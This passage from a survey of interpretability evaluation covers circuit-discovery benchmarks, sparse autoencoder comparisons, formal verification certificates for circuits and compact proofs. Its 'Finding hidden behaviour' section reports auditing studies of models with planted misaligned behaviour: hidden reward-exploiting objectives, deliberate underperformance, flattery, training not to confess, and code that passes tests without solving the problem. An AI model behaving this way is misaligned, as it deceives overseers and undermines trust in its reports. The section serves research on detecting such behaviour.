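The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task well, while the circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower when they behave like the model, with 0 as its best value. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1.5, CPR would be 1.5, which is higher than the 1 a perfect imitation of the model would get, and CMD would be 0.5. Both scores depend mostly on large circuits, although small circuits are the ones people can hope to understand. A method whose circuits failed completely with fewer than 10% of the model's edges, but matched the model perfectly above that, would have a CMD of only about 0.1.

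The table shows results for the indirect object task. For the planted circuit, which comes from InterpBench, the score is the AUROC for telling true edges from false ones. The other columns give CMD, for which lower is better.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
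| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to simultaneously estimate the effect of patching each edge. The integrated-gradient versions repeat the estimate at several points to make it more accurate, and the version applied to inputs was the best method on average over all the tasks and both scores. The information flow routes method makes no interventions and keeps an edge if the vector it carries closely resembles the vector at the receiving end.

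Success on the planted circuit was a poor guide to success on the trained models. On the planted circuit, information flow routes did as well as integrated gradients on inputs, but on GPT-2 they did far worse. Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but worse than random on the planted circuit. Gupta and colleagues had described their networks as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on the most advanced language models. The results for exact patching count against using the test to rule out methods, but not conclusively. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and their comparison included only one planted circuit. The method's low CMD on GPT-2 also doesn't show that it found the true circuit there.

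A method that succeeded on one trained model did not reliably succeed on another either. Exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.49 on Qwen for the same task. In a later public competition on the same benchmark, a new method for scoring whole paths through the network had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Another entry, which discards edges whose effects change sign when the training examples are resampled, was at or near the top for most models and tasks. But for Llama on multiple-choice questions, its CMD was 0.45, against 0.09 for plain attribution patching. The organisers found no clear winner. The resampling entry did especially well on CMD, while an average of four methods did best on CPR.

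In the benchmark's other track, researchers propose an algorithm, and the method has to locate one of its variables in the model's activations. For addition, the variable might be the carried 1. If researchers replace the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score on most tasks is interchange intervention accuracy.

Distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed algorithm to train a set of directions for each variable, did best overall. When Gemma answered multiple-choice questions, it located the position of the right answer with an average accuracy of 77% across layers, compared with 63% for selecting raw dimensions of the activations, 51% for selecting sparse autoencoder features, and 44% for swapping the whole vector. On the other tasks, sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than raw dimensions. No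 method found convincing evidence of a carried 1. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not compute one, so a low score can mean either that the method failed or that the proposed algorithm was wrong.

One team in the later competition raised the scores by using a non-linear mapping. On Llama, average accuracy for the country of a city rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible mapping may have learned the variable by itself, and they call for more controls. Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen even with random networks.

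All these results come from tasks that the models do well. The published comparisons leave out pairs where the model is right less than 75% of the time, and most of the variable tests also drop individual prompts that the model gets wrong. A method could therefore lead both rankings and still not help explain a model's mistakes.

### Finding hidden behaviour

Researchers can also plant a behaviour instead of a circuit and ask investigators who don't know what the behaviour is to find it. The behaviour might be a trojan, where a particular trigger sets off an unusual response, or a more general habit or aim. This test is closer to how developers might use interpretability, but it checks whether a method leads investigators to the right conclusion about what a model does, not whether the method identifies the mechanism.

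Early versions of these games used human investigators. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in how its responses are rewarded, and three of four teams discovered it. In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues, access to the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. Such games are expensive, and investigators who have learned the answer cannot play the same game again.

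Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the test. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. The team ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

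| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box. They make the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or finish a reply that someone else has started. A second language model supplies varied prompts for them. When the investigator had to write these prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, and the investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

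The white-box tools, which read or change activations, helped on one kind of model. These were models in which the team had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. Their average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. The rate barely changed for the equivalent models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by more than 3 percentage points on average. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and more strongly against confession, no tool raised it by more than 2.1 points. A team that had tested only the easiest group would have concluded that white-box tools help.

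Averages hide some large differences between behaviours. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing particular laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed towards regulation and criticism of government, and 15 of 16 with automated prefilling. The team had used this model and 11 others to develop its tools, so the success isn't fully held-out. No white-box tool helped with another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Sampling user messages revealed it in up to 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

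A tool can provide the right evidence without leading the investigator to the right answer. One model wrote code to pass specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The test therefore measures the tool and its user together. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between evidence and answer to narrow somewhat as agents improve, and the tools might rank differently with a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5.

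Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. Training a model on a narrow set of examples changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations, whereas a behaviour that develops over the whole of training could be more spread out. Success rates on AuditBench may therefore overstate how well the tools would work on behaviours that were not planted.

### Comparisons with simple baselines

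The most extensive comparisons with simpler tools have involved sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained ordinary probes on a language model's raw activations, and sparse autoencoder probes on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

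The researchers tested whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to five kinds of ordinary probe improved results. For each task, they picked the probe with the best score on validation data and then measured it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. When some of the training labels were wrong, a sparse autoencoder probe did no better on average than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

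Eight tasks tested distribution shift, for instance by using test examples in another language or replacing the historical figures in the training examples with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally did better here too. On a task about whether a sentence mentions a living room, one of the eight features in a small sparse autoencoder probe had the description "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Using only the most relevant feature improved the probe's score on the shifted examples by 0.024. Readable features helped to diagnose the problem but hadn't prevented it. Eight tasks are a small sample of possible shifts, but the results don't support the hope that a probe built from readable concepts will transfer better.

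*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which means making a model include a concept in its responses. The tests covered 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. A language model wrote examples with and without each concept, and the detection test included sentences that use a related word in a different sense. For steering, another model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a response with any rating of 0 scores 0.

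Asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer a model, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best ways to detect a concept was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it, and use the result as a direction. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task.

Such a comparison tests the feature's description along with the feature. The concepts came from existing automated descriptions, many of which are too broad or wrong. A feature that steers perfectly towards baseball will fail if it is described as "numbers". Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. Among features whose activity matched a tag, they kept those with a strong effect on the model's output, then selected the best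 50 pairs of feature and tag. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used the same strength for all features.

With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but remained behind prompting. The researchers tuned their procedure on one layer and seven sites and tested it on another layer and four more sites, so the improvement is not just a result of tuning. However, AxBench tests whether a method can steer towards a concept on request, and selecting the 50 best pairs shows only that some features steer well. The new labels also require tagged data, so the method loses one of the main advantages of sparse autoencoders, which is that they find features without any labels.

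### Usefulness or understanding

Researchers disagree about what interpretability is for, so these results matter more to some than to others. Barez and colleagues distinguish a pragmatic orientation, where the goal is progress on measurable tasks related to safety, from an ambitious one, where the goal is a complete account of the mechanism.

Kantamneni and colleagues point out that nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, so researchers have judged sparse autoencoders by substitutes such as reconstruction error. A substitute can improve without anyone understanding the model better. The pragmatic argument is that if the features capture something real about the model, they should help with a practical task that is hard to fake, and help more than a simple alternative would. Kantamneni and colleagues found only a few earlier cases of such help, each a detailed study of one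 example. Their own work shows why the comparison with an alternative matters. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed good at exposing poor-quality data and misleading patterns in it, but simpler methods did this about as well.

Those who put understanding first reply that a practical test can reward the wrong thing. Prompting is the best steering method on AxBench, but we learn nothing from it about how the model represents a concept. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Lee and colleagues argue that a test based only on outputs can't distinguish a model that reasons soundly from one that relies on a fragile shortcut when the two behave identically. Joshi and colleagues warn that researchers who don't know why a method worked can't say where it will stop working.

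The pragmatists have a good answer to part of this: claims to understand a mechanism have often failed to transfer too. Lee and colleagues themselves list problems with many proposed features: changing one affects several behaviours, the effect varies between similar inputs, and different features seem to control the same behaviour. They also give examples of practical success, including one in which doctors corrected the intermediate concepts in a model that reads knee X-rays and its predictions improved significantly.

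The right standard depends on the claim. Someone who recommends a sparse autoencoder for detecting harmful requests has to show that it beats a linear probe on new kinds of request, even if they have described its features correctly. Someone who claims that a model computes a particular variable needs evidence from interventions and controls, and that claim can be true even if prompting performs better. The two standards should agree most closely on tasks where simple methods fail and knowledge of the mechanism ought to help. The hardest AuditBench models seem to be such a case, since automated prompting adds little there, but white-box tools have so far done no better on them than ordinary conversation.

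## Guarantees for nearby inputs and nearby datasets

A certificate is a guarantee, either proved or given with a stated confidence, that a property holds throughout a defined region, which benchmarks and held-out tests can't establish. The region might contain every image within a small distance of a given photograph, or every dataset that differs from the discovery set by a few examples.

### Neural network verification

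A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a permitted set makes a network produce a forbidden output. Researchers mostly use verifiers to show that slightly altering an input, such as the pixels of an image, can't change a classifier's answer.

Most verifiers work by calculating bounds. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 1 and 2, two neurons both equal $x$, and the output is one neuron minus the other, so it is always 0. A simple verifier bounds each neuron separately between 1 and 2, and from those bounds calculates that the output lies between −1 and 1. This bound is sound, because it never excludes a value that the network can produce, but it is loose. If the verifier splits the inputs into 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2, the bound tightens to between −0.5 and 0.5, and further splits tighten it more. Better verifiers also track how the neurons depend on each other.

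A verifier can prove a property, find a counterexample, or give no answer within the time allowed. If it gives no answer, the property may still be true. For networks whose only nonlinear step is to set negative numbers to zero, an exact answer is possible in principle, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient on every case.

### Certifying a circuit against its model

Verifiers take a single network as input, but testing faithfulness means comparing a circuit with the whole model. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) therefore place a copy of the circuit alongside the model and treat the pair as one larger network. The verifier then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$.

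They define two properties. Let $M(z)$ be the model's output on input $z$, and let $C(z; a)$ be the circuit's output when the parts outside it have activity $a$. A circuit is input-robust over a region $Z$ if

$$|C(z; a) - M(z)| \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

with $a$ fixed, for instance at zero. Here the model and the circuit receive the same input, and the input varies. A circuit is patching-robust if, for each reference input $x$,

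$$|C(x; a) - M(x)| \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } a \in H(Z)$$

where $H(Z)$ is all the activity that inputs in $Z$ can produce in the parts outside the circuit. In this case the circuit's input stays the same and the substitute activity varies, so the certificate covers infinitely many patches instead of a sample.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole model and try to remove one part at a time. The certified version removes a part only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance throughout the region. The sampling version checks only the original images. Each circuit came from a batch of three images of the same class. The region let every pixel value shift by up to 0.015 for CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and by up to 0.01 for MNIST (handwritten digits). The tolerance for both was 2 on the logit of the correct class.

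| Network | Parts | Size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size of certified circuits | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| German traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 seconds |
| Runway images for aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 seconds |

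Most of the sampled circuits failed on inputs very close to the images used to find them, and a few extra parts were enough to prevent this. The certified circuits were all robust, but that result is uninformative because their construction guarantees it. Sampling took less than half a second on every network.

How often the sampled circuits fail depends on what counts as agreement. On MNIST, 73% of them passed when the correct digit only had to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, and 6% passed when every logit had to stay within 4 of the model's. Under the lead requirement, the certified circuits were more than twice as large as the sampled ones (12.0 neurons against 5.2). The tolerance on the correct logit places no limit on the other logits, so a circuit could satisfy it and still favour a different digit.

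For patching, 46.4% of the CIFAR-10 circuits found with zero ablation and 33.3% of those found with mean ablation were robust. The certified circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they barely narrowed down which filters matter. The difficulty of the test also depends on the region that supplies the substitute activity. If that region is a small neighbourhood of the same images, the parts outside the circuit still carry most of their usual information, so passing is weaker evidence than it would be with activity from unrelated images.

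### Degrees of minimality

A certificate of faithfulness is easy to get for a circuit that contains the whole model, so it needs to come with some guarantee about size. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four degrees of minimality, using a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are each 0 or 1. It has six parts:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

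The network combines all six parts with exclusive or, written $\oplus$. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful if it outputs $x_2$ on all four possible inputs.

| Degree | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | All six parts: $v_1$ is essential, though $v_6$ is not |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
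| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit consists of the first five parts, but removing any one of them changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal.

Testing one part at a time can miss parts that are only removable together, as the circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ shows. Removing $v_2$ alone breaks the circuit because nothing then cancels $v_3$, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which works perfectly. The two strictest examples have no parts in common. One uses $x_2$ directly, and the other computes it from $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$. So a circuit can be proven to contain nothing superfluous and still not be the only explanation.

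Stronger guarantees take more checks. In their study of the computational complexity of circuit discovery, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) give a procedure that finds a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search. It puts the parts in order, removes half of them, and then removes more if the circuit still works or fewer if it doesn't. For 72 parts this takes at most seven checks. Trying to remove each part once takes 72, and repeating the passes until no single part can be removed takes up to 2,628. Each check in the CIFAR-10 experiment took about 40 seconds on average. Finding the smallest faithful circuit by checking every subset of the 72 filters would be infeasible, because there are $2^{72}$ subsets, or about 5 billion trillion. Hadad and colleagues cite Adolfi's team, among others, for showing that explanations with formal guarantees are often computationally intractable.

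### Why monotonicity matters

Trying to remove each part once is enough to guarantee a subset-minimal circuit if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Suppose the search kept part $c$ because the circuit failed without it, but some smaller circuit inside the final one passes without $c$. Adding parts to this smaller circuit would rebuild the circuit that failed when the search removed $c$. Monotonicity implies that the rebuilt circuit passes, which is a contradiction.

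The toy network is not monotonic, since $v_1$ passes alone but adding $v_2$ makes it fail. Ordinary faithfulness scores aren't monotonic either. For example, adding the negative and backup name movers to the indirect object circuit widened its faithfulness gap. With a threshold between the two values, the smaller circuit would pass and the larger one would fail.

Hadad and colleagues prove that their test becomes monotonic under three conditions. The test must require input and patching robustness together, the patches must come from a region at least as large as the input region, and any mixture of activity from different inputs in the patching region must be activity that a single input there could produce. The last condition is demanding, because combining half of the activity from one image with half from another usually gives a pattern that no image produces.

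When monotonicity does hold, it can also be used to prove that a circuit is as small as possible. A blocking set is a set of parts whose removal from the full model breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. For example, if the blocking sets are $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{c, d\}$, a faithful circuit must have at least two parts, and the only candidate with two is $\{a, c\}$. The team searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons in the MNIST network. In some runs the size of the one-pass circuit equalled the resulting lower limit, so no faithful circuit could have been smaller.

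All of this work used networks with 8 to 72 parts. The MNIST network has about 10,500 weights, while GPT-2 small has 124 million.

### Replacement models under changes of wording

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply verification to language models by certifying one layer's replacement at a time. They ask whether sparse autoencoders and transcoders still imitate the model and show the same features when a sentence's wording changes slightly.

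They took sentences from Wikipedia articles, chose a word with many meanings in each, and altered the text before it. For a minor change, they replaced one word with a synonym, and for a major change, a language model rephrased the sentence. For each layer, they recorded the activations at the chosen word for every version of a sentence and found the smallest box containing them. They then searched the box for the point that most altered the 20 strongest features.

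They measured the change with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If two lists of 20 share $s$ features, the index is $s/(40-s)$. The sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 was affected most. In its worst layer the index was 0.27 after a minor change, equivalent to keeping about 8 or 9 of the 20 features, and 0.05 after a major change, equivalent to keeping about 2. GPT-2's transcoder was affected much less, with indices of 0.70 and 0.38. Replacements for four other models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, fell between these two on minor changes.

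These figures describe the worst point the search found in the box, which may not correspond to any sentence. If two paraphrases have activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (1, 0), which neither of them produces. The problem is worse in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The paper's main example changes "someone" to "somebody" in a question about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. By searching the box, Ladner and Althoff found activations for which features about biology disappear from the top of the list, which could mislead a safety reviewer who relied on those features. The example doesn't show that the altered sentence itself would have hidden them.

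The certificate bounds the largest error that a replacement makes in any coordinate at any point in the box. Searching the box for points with large errors gives a lower bound, and a proof gives an upper bound. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the upper bound was typically below 1, which is about the size of the change that the altered wording made to the activations themselves. Both bounds rose sharply in later layers, so loose proofs do not fully explain the poor results there.

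Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 to keep its error small throughout the box lowered the upper limit by about 90%. The median limit was still about 50, which is large given that the boxes typically extended no more than 0.7 from their centres in any coordinate. Retraining helped only when the boxes were fairly large. For boxes that extended just 0.01, it raised the median limit from 11 to 30.

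Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were proven to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. The others may also stay, since a feature counts as safe only if fewer than 20 others could overtake it. The measure also fits the retrained autoencoder badly. The autoencoder averaged 14 active features on unaltered sentences, so its top 20 must often include inactive ones.

A change in the features doesn't necessarily mean the replacement is inaccurate, because an accurate description of a fragile model should change when the model's output does. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token for 21% of the minor paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number of guaranteed features mainly to this fragility. That is plausible, but the 21% comes from real paraphrases and the feature result from whole boxes, so the two can't be compared directly.

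The guarantees for individual layers also don't combine into a guarantee for the whole model. Each box is based on activations recorded at that layer, not on a proof about what the previous layers can produce. Combining the guarantees would require proving that every point in one box maps to a point inside the next. Ladner and Althoff report that their box at layer 6 is about five times too small for this.

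### How much circuits vary with the discovery set

A certificate for a fixed circuit does not show whether slightly different data would have led to a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats circuit discovery as an estimation problem. Every edge has some effect on each prompt. The researcher averages these effects over the discovery set, then uses a selection rule to choose a circuit based on the averages. Because the averages are estimates, the resulting circuit is also uncertain.

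They first measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, by patching every edge separately for every prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

This can alter a circuit. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, their effects vary independently across prompts, and only one edge can be included. With 100 prompts and standard deviations of half the mean, the weaker edge will have the higher measured average about 23% of the time. If the standard deviations equal the means, this rises to about 36%. The selection rule makes the difference between the edges look larger than it is, because an edge that falls just short is left out entirely.

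Méloux and colleagues then tested EAP-IG, the integrated-gradient version of attribution patching, on three tasks and three models. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index of their edges.

| What changed between runs | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Examples resampled from the same dataset | 0.56 |
| A new dataset from the same generator | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

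Two circuits of 100 edges with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 edges. Surprisingly, resampling changed the circuits most, even though resampled datasets contain no new examples. Méloux and colleagues suggest that sampling noise changes individual edges, while the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes, but new datasets should contain sampling noise too. The averages also aren't strictly comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks.

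The settings of the method mattered even more. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 28 and 10 edges for the task of completing a later year. The circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, yet each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so their faithfulness scores gave no reason to prefer one to the other. Some of the other instability is less surprising. On the indirect object task, all the circuits found in that model disagreed with it on at least 69% of prompts, and there is little reason to expect circuits that fit so badly to resemble each other.

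Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They acknowledge that their measure treats all edges alike, so a circuit could have a stable core even when the overlap is low. Instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct, because more data or a more accurate estimate might reduce it.

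### Certifying the result of a search

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to guarantee stability instead of measuring it. Their procedure works with any circuit-finding method:

1. Delete each example from the discovery set at random with probability $p$, and run the method on what is left.
2. Repeat this many times (they use 1,000) and count how often each part of the model appears in the circuit.
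3. Include a part if its true share of the votes is above a threshold $\tau$ with high confidence, and exclude it if the share of votes against it is.
4. Abstain on all other parts, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers any $r$ edits to the discovery set, where an edit adds, removes or replaces an example. The random deletions remove all the edited examples with probability $p^r$. When they do, the original and edited datasets leave the same subset, so the method returns the same circuit. The edits can therefore change a part's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. A part that starts above $\tau$ keeps its majority if $\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq 0.5$, and solving for $r$ gives

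$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. For image classifiers the team used a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion rate of 0.6:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln 0.55}{\ln 0.6} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{-0.598}{-0.511} \right\rfloor = \lfloor 1.17 \rfloor = 1$$

One edit can lower a share of 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority, but two edits could lower it to 0.31. The certificate therefore covers a change to only one of the 50 images in each discovery set.

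Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same after a single edit to the dataset, but their proof shows only that each certified part keeps its majority. A part whose share falls from 0.95 to 0.55 is below the threshold, so a new run would abstain on it and leave it out. Even a part with a unanimous vote may be left out. If the base method drops the part whenever one particular new image is present, adding that image lowers the part's share from 1 to 0.6. Parts that narrowly missed the threshold could also enter the circuit after an edit.

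Larger radii require more deletion. On one language task, the team used a threshold of 0.9 and a deletion rate of 0.99, which gives a radius of 50. But the discovery set had 100 prompts, so the subsets contained only one prompt on average, and purely random deletion would leave about 37% of them empty. In image models with 50 images per class, accuracy fell noticeably at large radii but recovered with 1,000 images.

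Running a method 1,000 times need not take 1,000 times as long, because the calculations for each image can be reused. Certifying a circuit in ResNet-101, an image classifier, took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for an ordinary search.

### Stable circuits that disagree with the model

Stability alone is easy to achieve. If a method returns the same circuit whatever data it receives, even an empty circuit, every vote will be unanimous. The certificate is useful only if other evidence shows that the circuit is right.

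Anani and colleagues use accuracy as that evidence. For each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found a circuit in ResNet-101, set everything else to zero, and measured how often the circuit identified the class correctly. They then repeated the test on four kinds of unfamiliar image.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
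| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-O (objects from outside the labelled classes) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The certified circuits were also smaller, keeping 34% of the model's channels on ImageNet, while the ordinary circuits kept 70%. Anani and colleagues conclude that certification removes parts that respond to misleading cues and keeps those that represent the concept.

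However, this measure doesn't track faithfulness. On ImageNet-A, the full model classifies 7% of images correctly and the certified circuits 94%, so they must disagree on at least 87% of the images. A faithful circuit would reproduce the model's mistakes and score about 7%. The test also shows each circuit only images of its own class, so a circuit that output that class for every image would score 100%. The ImageNet-O result is a warning sign, because the circuits almost always output their own class even though the objects in those images belong to none of the classes. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how well it distinguishes its own class from the rest.

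Some evidence suggests that the circuits respond to relevant features. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified channels respond to watch faces, whereas many of the channels on which the method abstained respond to hands and wrists. But if the model uses wrists to recognise watches, an explanation of the model has to include those channels, even though removing them may make the circuit better at detecting watches.

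Abstention can also discard parts that matter only on rare inputs. Suppose a part matters on only one of 50 images, and a method includes the part only when the subset it receives contains that image. Deletion leaves the image in 40% of subsets, so the part gets 40% of the votes and the procedure abstains.

Other details make the comparison more favourable to the certified circuits than it looks. The ordinary ImageNet test used the same images as the discovery set. For every kind of test image, the team reported the circuit size that gave the best score on it. The language tasks used held-out prompts, but the team also chose the best of nine combinations of threshold and deletion rate for the certified circuits. The advantage nearly disappeared in a vision transformer, where certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about 2 percentage points at their best sizes. Still, in ResNet-101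 the certified circuits did clearly better than circuits chosen by a simple majority of the same 1,000 votes, so the strict threshold has an effect beyond averaging.

### Outside the certified region

A local certificate doesn't constrain what happens beyond its region. Suppose a circuit computes $x$ and the model computes

$$x + 100 \max(0, x - 1)$$

The model and the explanation agree exactly for every $x$ from 0 to 1, and a verifier can prove it. At $x = 1.1$ they differ by 10. A different model that computes $x$ everywhere would get the same certificate, so we can't use the certificate to determine which of the two models we have.

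Researchers also cannot cover all inputs with small regions. If each pixel in an image of a handwritten digit runs from 0 to 1, and each region lets every pixel shift by up to 0.01 either way, covering every possible 784-pixel image would take $50^{784}$ regions. Most of those images would be meaningless, but the realistic ones are also far apart on this scale. For example, moving a digit sideways by a few pixels changes many pixel values by much more than 0.01.

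The same limit applies to datasets. A certificate for one edit covers replacing one photograph of a crocodile, but not switching to a new collection of 50 crocodile drawings. Even if the new collection led to the same circuit, the certificate wouldn't show that the circuit matches the model on drawings. That would require a certificate like those of Hadad and colleagues, which wouldn't show that a new search would find the same circuit.

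Enlarging the region lets the certificate cover many more images, but it can also require a circuit that includes almost the whole network. When Hadad and colleagues widened the permitted shift on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the certified circuits grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.75 of the network's 31.

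## Proofs that cover every input

Local certificates only cover inputs close to a given example. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on how well a model performs over all its possible inputs. Running the model on every input would also prove such a bound, but most models have far too many inputs. A compact proof uses an explanation of the model to reach a bound with much less computation.

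The models in the study read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. There are only $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, so the team could check them all and compare each proved bound with the true accuracy. They trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

### The theorem and its proof

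The theorem has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\left[f(l, M(t))\right] \geq b$$

where $t$ is an input, $l$ is the correct answer, $M(t)$ is the model's output and $f$ scores that output. Gross and colleagues score a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and let $D$ give every sequence the same probability. The theorem then means that the model's accuracy is at least $b$.

The proof combines a computation $C$, which takes the model's weights and returns a number, with a mathematical argument $Q$ that this number never exceeds the true expected score, whatever the weights are. Running $C$ on the trained weights gives the lower bound $b$, and the full proof consists of $Q$ and a record of that run. Because $Q$ holds for all weights, a mistaken explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it false.

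$Q$ is short compared with the record of the run, so the team measures a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in $C$. They also report how this number grows with the size of the model and its inputs. They measure tightness as $b$ divided by the true accuracy. A proof that accuracy is at least zero takes no work and has a tightness of 0, while a brute-force proof, which runs the model on every sequence, has a tightness of 1.

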